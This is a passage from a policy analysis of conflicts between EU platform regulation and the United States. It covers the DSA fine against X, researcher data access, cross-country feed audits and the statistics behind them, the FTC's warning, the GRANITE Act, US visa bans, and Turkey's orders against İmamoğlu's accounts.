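The Republicans' complaint about American data is stronger. According to the decision, researchers outside the EU qualify if they study risks in the EU, and their projects may include posts from elsewhere if these help explain those risks. European law could therefore give researchers access to some public posts by Americans.

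Jackson and Szóka answer that anyone can see these posts and that X sells the same data. X's commercial package cost $5,000 a month, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). Jackson and Szóka's answer addresses the privacy objection better than the sovereignty one, because the EU would still be setting terms on which an American company hands over Americans' posts. Still, an order to disclose posts is much milder than an order to remove them worldwide.

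### X's plan to comply

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the archive and for data access. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the main promises:

- a faster archive with better search, more information about each advertisement and a way for software to query it
- free access for eligible researchers, with quicker decisions
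- terms of service that no longer forbid those researchers to scrape public data, meaning to collect it automatically from the site

X has six months to do all this and must then submit an independent audit of the changes. The decision gave X a separate deadline of 90 working days to fix the checkmark, so the plan does not cover it.

The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient in June, mainly because of the proposed audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points. Bekavac and Palmieri similarly worry that an auditor could confirm that X has an application form and a fee waiver without checking what researchers receive. X promises researchers "appropriate volumes" of data without saying how much that is.

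The French study suggests a better test of the archive. An auditor could collect 250 advertisements that real users saw and search the archive for each one. At the old rate, the auditor would find about 145. The same method would work for posts, and it would give the Commission a number to compare from year to year. TikTok's archive will need similar checks. TikTok avoided a fine over its archive by making binding commitments, including to show advertisements in full as they appeared in users' feeds, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

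### Comparing countries from outside

An archive can't show whether a feed treats two countries differently. To study that, Saffari and Pierri set up 36 TikTok accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, with three accounts in each country for each of four stated ages (13, 16, 19 and 40). Software scrolled through the feeds, later ran searches, and collected 36,971 videos. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled a sample of them as harmful or not.

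This is the share it labelled harmful when the accounts only scrolled, for two of the four ages:

| Stated age | France | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24.5% | 27.9% | 23.7% |
| 19 | 22.5% | 48.6% | 38.4% |

Italy had the highest rate at every age. The "harmful" label includes sexually suggestive videos, which TikTok restricts for minors but allows for adults, and these made up more than half of the Italian total. The rates therefore don't measure how often TikTok broke its own rules.

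The model is also imprecise, scoring 0.42 for agreement with native speakers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Saffari and Pierri combined the scrolling and search results and corrected for the model's errors in each country, Italy kept its lead for the three younger ages, but France overtook it at age 40.

They then looked for why Italy had the highest rate. Among videos that also appeared in another country's feeds, Italy's rate was 19.2%, no higher than the other countries'. Among videos that appeared only in Italy, it was 41.7%. Translation problems don't explain the difference between countries, because English-language videos also had a higher rate in Italian feeds than in French ones. The difference seems to come from the videos TikTok shows only to Italians. Either Italian creators upload more of this material or TikTok moderates it less well, and an outsider can't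 tell which.

When the accounts searched for words such as "casino" or "blood" in the local language, 35% to 56% of the results were harmful. A high figure is unsurprising for such queries, but 13-year-olds got nearly as much adult material as adults did. After these few searches, the recommendation feeds returned to roughly their earlier state.

Search engines are easier to compare because a tester can send the same query from several places at once. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) ran 25 bots in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal before the 2024 European elections. The bots put neutral queries, such as "European elections 2024", to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, in English and in each country's main language. The bots collected 1,455 first pages with eight results each.

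Among results that named a party or politician, all four search engines named the radical right most often. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it got more mentions than all other political families combined. The pattern held in most countries, but not for Google in Germany and Austria. The researchers compared Google's results with polls, past votes and news coverage, and concluded that the far right was still over-represented. However, they counted mentions in headlines and web addresses, so a headline warning about a far-right party counted the same as one praising it, and the results show only how visible each party was, not whether search engines favoured it.

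Bots run from abroad can only imitate being in a country. Saffari and Pierri used VPNs, which TikTok might recognise and treat differently. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) used a commercial search tool to set the location. It put the same 120 queries to Google in English in 11 countries and repeated them in the local language in four of them, which helps to separate the effect of language from that of place. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube, used the most convincing but least convenient method, running its bots on computers physically in Kyrgyzstan.

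Donated data avoids the problem because volunteers are where they seem to be and their feeds reflect years of ordinary use. But people who agree to share their feeds may be unusually interested in politics or privacy. Comparing countries would require volunteers of similar ages and interests in each.

### How many accounts are enough?

A feed audit can collect thousands of videos and still contain little independent evidence. In an invented test, 50 accounts in Portugal and 50 in Nigeria each receive 200 videos. The testers find that 12% of the videos in one country and 9% in the other are about police violence. With 10,000 videos per country, they might treat every video as a separate observation and calculate

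z = 0.03 / √(0.105 × 0.895 × 2/10,000) ≈ 6.9

Here 0.03 is the gap between the two shares, 0.105 is their average, and 0.895 is 1 minus that average. By convention, a z above about 1.96 counts as statistically significant, and a value of 6.9 would almost never arise by chance.

But videos in one feed are not independent. An account that lingers on one protest clip will soon get more of them, as the rabbit-hole example showed. Statisticians measure this likeness with a within-account correlation, ρ. If m is the number of videos per account, the effective sample is the total number of videos divided by

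1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.1, so individual accounts' shares typically differ from their country's average by about ten percentage points. The divisor is then 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and the 10,000 videos are equivalent to about 478 independent ones. The z falls to about 1.5. If the two countries' feeds were the same, a gap at least this large would appear by chance roughly 13% of the time.

Collecting more videos from the same accounts barely helps, as the table shows. Spreading the same number of videos over more accounts does.

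| Accounts per country | Videos per account | Effective sample per country | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 478 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 496 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 50 | 1,695 | 2.8 |

Real audits can have this problem too. Saffari and Pierri recalculated the margins of error for their search sessions with results grouped by account, and most barely changed. This is reassuring, but three accounts per group are too few to show how much accounts differ. For the scrolling results in the table above, they had no record of which account received which video, so those margins treat videos as independent. The error bars in the search-engine study also treat each mention as separate, although the researchers ran another test that allows for some clustering.

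Too few accounts can also make a platform look guilty. Solarova and colleagues illustrate their approach with a test of advertisements shown to simulated minors and adults. They would conclude that a platform profiles minors unless the minors see significantly fewer advertisements that match their interests than the adults do. With 50 accounts in each group and the numbers above, a platform that had cut such advertisements by a quarter would fail. A better test would compare minors who watch gaming videos with minors who watch beauty videos. If the platform ignores their profiles, both groups should see much the same advertisements. Testers can decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

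Even if testers found a significant gap between Portugal and Nigeria, they would not know its cause. Nigerians may post more clips of police violence, or watch more of them, or X may demote the clips in only one country. To tell whether demotion caused the gap, the testers would need to follow the same clips in both countries, preferably with X's own records of what it did to each.

### Why data from one region is not enough

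Those records are hard to get for more than one region. Article 40 is meant for studying risks in the EU, and *Data Access for Researchers* points out that this limits both the data researchers can request and what they can do with it. Marsh and Seiling think access should now extend to someone who collects posts about elections worldwide to learn how the same actors might target a European vote. A researcher who wants to know whether X demotes protest videos in Nigeria probably would not qualify unless she could connect the question to a risk in Europe.

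Suppose X's internal records show that it demoted 40% of clips of police violence for viewers in the EU. If the figure is also 40% in Nigeria and the United States, X is probably applying a global rule. If it is 5% in those countries, X is probably applying a regional rule in Europe. The European data are the same in both cases, so someone who sees only those data can't tell whether X has one standard or two, or whether the European figure is unusually high.

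The same gap affects the argument about the Brussels effect. To find out whether the DSA has cut the audience of the woman in Ohio with the exaggerated vaccine video, a researcher would need to know how often TikTok demoted such videos in the United States before and after the law took effect. This data would be the best test of the House Republicans' claim, though they object when European law gives researchers American data.

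A platform could fill much of this gap without sharing anyone's posts. For each rule, it could publish how many items it reviewed and how many it removed or demoted each month in every country where it operates. Outside researchers could then at least see where the same written rule produces very different results and ask the company why.

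## Responding when governments' demands conflict

X has promised to give researchers free access to its public data under European law, but the American government has asked a European court to let it argue against the decision that led to the promise. A company facing conflicting demands can comply only in the country that made the demand, contest the demand in court, publish it, withdraw the feature at issue, or leave the country. It can also combine these responses. When Turkey ordered X to hide Ekrem İmamoğlu's account in 2025, X hid it in Turkey, challenged the order in court and published the order.

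### What each response costs

| Response | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply locally | Users in the country lose the content | X hid accounts in Turkey |
| Contest the demand | Legal fees and delay | X appealed against its EU fine |
| Disclose it | Penalties, if the law requires secrecy | The message board 4chan published Ofcom's letters |
| Limit a feature | Everyone in the country loses it | Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption in Britain |
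| Leave | The company loses the market, and users lose the service | Google stopped running a search engine for mainland China in 2010 |

Apple's case concerned privacy rather than moderation. In early 2025 the British government demanded access to encrypted data on Apple's cloud servers. Apple instead stopped offering that encryption to British users, according to an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Apple thus avoided building a back door that could have exposed users elsewhere, but British users lost protection against hackers as well as the police. That August, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. She did not make clear whether Britain had dropped it for everyone or only for Americans.

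Leaving a country is more tempting when its market is small and the possible fine depends on worldwide revenue. Suppose a company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion earns 5% of it in Britain and 20% in the EU, with a profit margin of 30% in both. Its annual profit is $150 million in Britain, where the maximum online safety fine would be $1 billion. If the company stayed but refused to comply, a 15% chance each year of paying that fine would cancel out its British profit. In the EU, its annual profit and the maximum DSA fine would both be $600 million, so it would break even only if it expected the maximum fine every year. Most companies will find it cheaper to comply than to leave or risk the fines.

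A company with no staff or assets in a country can also refuse its government's demands. Ofcom has fined 4chan, which operates from the United States, £20,000 and then another £520,000. 4chan refused to comply, sued Ofcom in Washington and published letters that the regulator had marked confidential. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, estimates in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (2026) that the case took about 2,800 hours of Ofcom's staff time and produced no compliance. He based the estimate on staffing figures that Ofcom released. Few large platforms could copy 4chan, because they have offices and advertisers in the countries that regulate them.

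### The FTC's warning against uniform policies

American officials have given large companies a different reason to resist foreign rules. On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about the DSA and British law. He warned that companies might save effort by applying "uniform policies across jurisdictions" and so censor Americans "even when the foreign government's requests do not technically require that". Ferguson therefore seems to accept that companies can often obey foreign laws without changing what Americans see. House Republicans had doubted this in their reports.

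His legal theory is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. He argues that a company may deceive Americans if it censors them to please a foreign government, because they don't reasonably expect this. It may also deceive them if it doesn't prominently disclose that government's role. He adds that applying a foreign government's requirements to people outside its country might be unfair.

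The case of the woman in Ohio whose vaccine video TikTok demoted would be a good test of an FTC deception claim. TikTok disclosed in its guidelines that it might bar such videos from the feed, so the FTC would struggle to show that the demotion itself deceived her. The FTC would have a better argument that TikTok should have disclosed that the DSA was the "primary motivation" for that round of updates, as TikTok put it internally. But it would need to show that this information mattered to users' decisions and that the DSA led TikTok to write this particular policy, which the documents don't establish.

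Unfairness is harder to prove. The FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The IAPP article points out that lost speech or information on a private platform is an especially difficult injury to establish. The First Amendment protects Americans only from censorship by their own government, so neither a platform nor a foreign regulator can violate it. American law has no general claim for "censorship" that the FTC could use to show harm.

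*Moody v. NetChoice* creates another problem for the theory. If a company has a First Amendment right to moderate by its own standards, it may be free to adopt a European standard it likes. An FTC order to abandon that standard could violate the right Ferguson says he wants to protect. The agency could more safely require a company to correct a false statement about why it adopted a rule.

The letter's argument is stronger on encryption, because a company that promises end-to-end encryption and supplies something weaker has broken a specific promise. The FTC has brought such cases before, including one against Zoom.

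Even a weak theory can change what companies do. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025), a note from the law firm Skadden, advises caution before applying uniform moderation policies worldwide. It also recommends telling American users when a foreign government's actions have led to a change, and checking whether foreign law forbids the disclosure. A company that applied a change worldwide under a secret foreign order might be unable to satisfy both governments. If it applied the change only in the region concerned, it would have nothing to explain to Americans.

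Ferguson's principle should also apply to American rules enforced abroad. If it is unfair to subject Americans to European speech rules, Europeans can make the same complaint about platforms that enforce American copyright law worldwide.

### The GRANITE Act

Congress could go further than the FTC by changing the law itself. Representative Michael Rulli, an Ohio Republican, introduced the federal GRANITE Act on 27 August 2026. It would forbid American courts to recognise or enforce a foreign judgment, fine, order or demand that enforces a "foreign censorship law". A law would meet the definition if it would conflict with the First Amendment in the United States and does at least one of these things:

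- has the main purpose or substantial effect of restricting or penalising expression
- targets expression because of its content, its viewpoint or the identity of the speaker
- compels a disclosure that would reasonably discourage such expression

The GRANITE Act is modeled on the SPEECH Act of 2010, which Congress passed unanimously to stop American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. The bill would extend this protection beyond defamation and court judgments to regulators' fines and emailed demands.

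Under the bill, an American who received such a demand could ask a federal court to declare it unenforceable, but could not win damages. It would remove foreign governments' immunity from these suits. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 currently protects them in most cases, and Ofcom has invoked it against 4chan.

The bill would probably help small American companies most. Byrne writes that the bill's ban on enforcement confirms a position American judges already take, so the main gains would be certainty and a chance to sue. Ofcom said in April 2026 that it had sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses. Almost all of them quietly complied, according to Rep. Davidson's office, which is promoting a rival bill, the HOMEFRONT Act. Byrne counts four public refusals, all by his own clients. However, a company that says nothing in public may have refused in private,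 and an information notice is different from an order to delete a post.

Large platforms would gain less from the bill. Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*, an article for a Swedish internet-freedom group, notes that most of them have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland. The EU could still collect a fine from those subsidiaries or from other assets in Europe. The bill also wouldn't stop a company from changing its global rules to keep its European business. An American ruling can also have little effect abroad. Google won one against the *Equustek* order, but the Canadian court left the order in place.

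Wyoming's version had a much stronger penalty. It would have let residents sue foreign governments for $1 million per violation or 10% of the defendant's American revenue, according to R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). Byrne, who co-wrote the bill, has since described the minimum differently, as the greater of $1 million and the largest fine the regulator had threatened. Ofcom can threaten a fine of at least £18 million each time, so by his account four emailed threats could have put its whole £72 million online safety budget at risk.

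Byrne would still prefer damages as a deterrent, but he thinks the federal bill will be easier to pass without them and expects it to stop most foreign demands anyway. The R Street Institute, a think tank that supports the federal bill, worries that large awards would attract people who sue for the money. It also thinks foreign relations are a job for Congress rather than for one state. Other countries could also respond to damages by removing American agencies' immunity in their own courts. A declaration alone gives them less reason to retaliate, but it also puts less pressure on Ofcom to stop.

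Neither version is law. Wyoming's House passed the state bill by 46 votes to 12 on 23 February 2026, according to the official record, *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (Wyoming Legislature, 2026). A Senate committee approved it, but the full Senate never considered it. Supporters then dropped the right to sue, and Wyoming legislators plan to try again in 2027 with a bill that only bars enforcement (Byrne, *The Diet GRANITE Act*, 2026). The federal bill is with the House Judiciary Committee, according to the tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 10174 (119th) Passage Likelihood* (2026). It will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

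### Visa bans on regulators and researchers

The State Department has put pressure on people rather than on foreign laws. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. An internal memo also covered anyone "complicit" in such censorship and their immediate families. The US District Court for the District of Columbia describes how the government used the policy in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

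In July 2025 the US State Department revoked the visas of a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, several of his colleagues and their family members. In December it told consular officers to check the employment histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire foreign staff, for fact-checking, content moderation and similar work. Officers who found such work were to seek grounds for refusing the visa.

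On 23 December, 18 days after the Commission fined X, Rubio barred five people from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had warned Elon Musk before the Trump interview. The other four had never regulated a platform. Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford lead groups that study hate and disinformation online, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg work for HateAid, a German charity that helps targets of online abuse. Ahmed was a permanent US resident, and the government had declared him deportable on 19 December.

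The European Commission condemned the bans and said it was ready to defend its right to make its own rules. French President Emmanuel Macron called them intimidation. Their objection is easiest to accept for the four campaigners, because a researcher who publishes a report or a charity that asks a platform to remove abuse is trying to persuade the company and cannot fine it. A government can reasonably protest, however, when a foreign official threatens a platform over an interview with an American candidate.

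The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Some members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and the coalition had suspended events in the United States. On 14 July, Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that the coalition would probably show that the policy burdens speech and association because of the views involved.

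The stay is temporary, and its scope remains unsettled. The case page of the Knight Institute, which represents the coalition, lists continuing arguments over a request to clarify the order (*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, 2026). These researchers are among the people who could measure whether European law suppresses American speech, so anyone who wants to know has reason to want them at work.

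### The American government joins X's appeal

X's owners are contesting the €120 million transparency fine before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. One applicant, the Nevada company X.AI Holdings, wants the court to annul the decision, or at least the part addressed to the company, or to cancel or reduce the fines (EUR-Lex, *X.AI Holdings v Commission*, 2026).

The United States asked to support related appeals by Musk and two X companies. The US Department of Justice announced the request on 24 September in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), about a month after Crofts (2026) reported it in *US government seeks to back X in Digital Services Act appeal*. The court must first decide whether to let the US government intervene. It refused a similar request in Apple's challenge to a €13 billion Irish tax bill.

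The Justice Department argues that the Commission tried to extend its authority to American companies that are neither present nor operating in its jurisdiction, according to B.T.'s *USA's regering vil slutte sig til Musks sag mod EU-bøde til X* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. The argument fits X poorly because X serves millions of Europeans. It may fit X.AI Holdings and Musk better, since the Commission included them because it treated the whole group as one economic unit. If the court accepts the argument only for them, fewer parties might have to pay, but X would still have to open its advertising archive and public data.

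The next day, the EU said it was "ready to defend" the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine after U.S. seeks to join* (2026). Members of the research coalition have also asked to join the case on the Commission's side. They explain in *CITR Members Intervene in DSA Court Case to uphold Data Access* that X's breaches kept researchers from using public data.

### What the November elections may change

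Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, so Jim Jordan will lose the chair of the House Judiciary Committee in January. He will lead the House Republicans instead, but without the power to subpoena companies' documents. David Kaye expects the chair to go to Jamie Raskin, a Democrat who has opposed Jordan's campaign (quoted in Jahangir and Jackson, 2026, *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe’s Digital Regulations?*).

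The GRANITE Act will probably be harder to get through a committee led by Raskin. But Democrats voted for the SPEECH Act in 2010, and some might support a narrow bill to protect small American websites from foreign fines.

The elections don't change who controls visas, trade talks or the Justice Department's position in X's appeal. One European researcher told Jahangir and Jackson that President Trump, weakened at home, might become even tougher with the EU. Companies should therefore expect fewer hearings about European law, but not necessarily less pressure from the White House.

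### İmamoğlu's campaign account

The governments in the transatlantic dispute have courts that can and do rule against them. Turkey's orders against İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, are a harder test of whether platforms should comply with local law. He is widely seen as President Erdoğan's main rival. He has been in detention since March 2025 and denies charges that include corruption, espionage and terrorism.

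A 2025 order covered Ekrem Imamoglu's main account, which has nearly 10 million followers. In August 2026 a Turkish court ordered X to also hide his presidential campaign's account, which had around 225,000 followers, in Turkey. *X is fighting a Turkish order to block Ekrem Imamoglu’s campaign account* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court cited national security and public order. X complied in Turkey but said it disagreed with the order and began proceedings to overturn it.

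The order came from a court, but it does poorly on the tests in Article 19. National security is a legitimate aim, yet the reported reasons are too broad to show how the account endangered it. Hiding a whole account also suppresses every future post, even one that only gives the time of a rally. If some posts did incite violence, the court could have ordered X to hide only those.

X blocked İmamoğlu's account only in Turkey, so people in other countries, such as Germany, can still read it. Complying locally also kept the rest of X open to Turkish journalists and opposition supporters, which matters because Turkey has blocked the whole network before. But the people who lost access include the voters İmamoğlu needs to reach. Foreign readers can't replace those voters, so the number of people who can still see the account is a poor measure of the loss.

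X's appeal may not help Turkish users in time. If X takes a year to win and the vote is in six months, the government will have used an unlawful order to keep the blocked account out of the campaign. X could ask the court to suspend the order during the appeal. It could also publish how many such appeals it has filed, how many it has won and how long each took, which would show whether going to court ever restores access for Turkish users.

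A company can restore an account it has hidden, but if it gives a government the name of an anonymous supporter and the police arrest her, it can't undo the harm. It should therefore be much more willing to refuse that kind of request, even at the risk that the government will block its service.

On balance, X's response was defensible as a way to keep the service open, but it abandoned this account's Turkish readers. X should say so plainly when it reports what it did. The response should not be called respect for local law, as a platform's decision to hide Holocaust denial in Germany might be.

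### What countries have agreed

International bodies have made more progress on how to regulate platforms than on which speech to restrict. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for the governance of digital platforms in 2023. Under these guidelines, companies should assess risks to human rights, follow international standards in design and moderation, be transparent, give users information and tools, and be accountable to the people they affect. Governments should keep regulators independent and restrict speech only as international law allows.

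UNESCO's guidelines aren't binding, and they let each state decide which content is illegal and what the penalties are. Turkey belongs to UNESCO and has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but İmamoğlu's accounts were still hidden. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

The Global Online Safety Regulators Network is smaller and more practical. Regulators from Australia, Fiji, Ireland and the UK founded it in 2022, and others have since joined. Members share experience and have issued joint statements on human rights and making their approaches more consistent. If several members accepted the same format for risk assessments, the Toronto company could save some work. But each member still enforces its own country's law, and the network has no power to decide whether an Australian order should apply in Britain.

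Neither body offers a way to settle the conflicts that X faces. Byrne would send foreign demands through mutual legal assistance treaties, under which American officials review a request before it reaches a company. These treaties mainly help prosecutors gather evidence of crimes, so they are better suited to investigating a death threat than to imposing a fine for a missing risk assessment.

The scholars' proposed agreement, which would keep the EU and the United States from imposing their speech rules on each other's citizens, is more promising because it directly addresses where each side's rules apply. Both sides already take similar positions. The Commission insists that the DSA applies only within the EU, and Ferguson objects to foreign rules mainly when companies apply them to Americans.

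They would still have to settle two difficult questions: whether European researchers may study Americans' public posts, and how to handle informal pressure, such as the Commission's request that platforms look into an American documentary about vaccines. An agreement limited to formal orders would not cover such requests, so the agreement should also require officials to publish any request that could affect what people in the other territory see.
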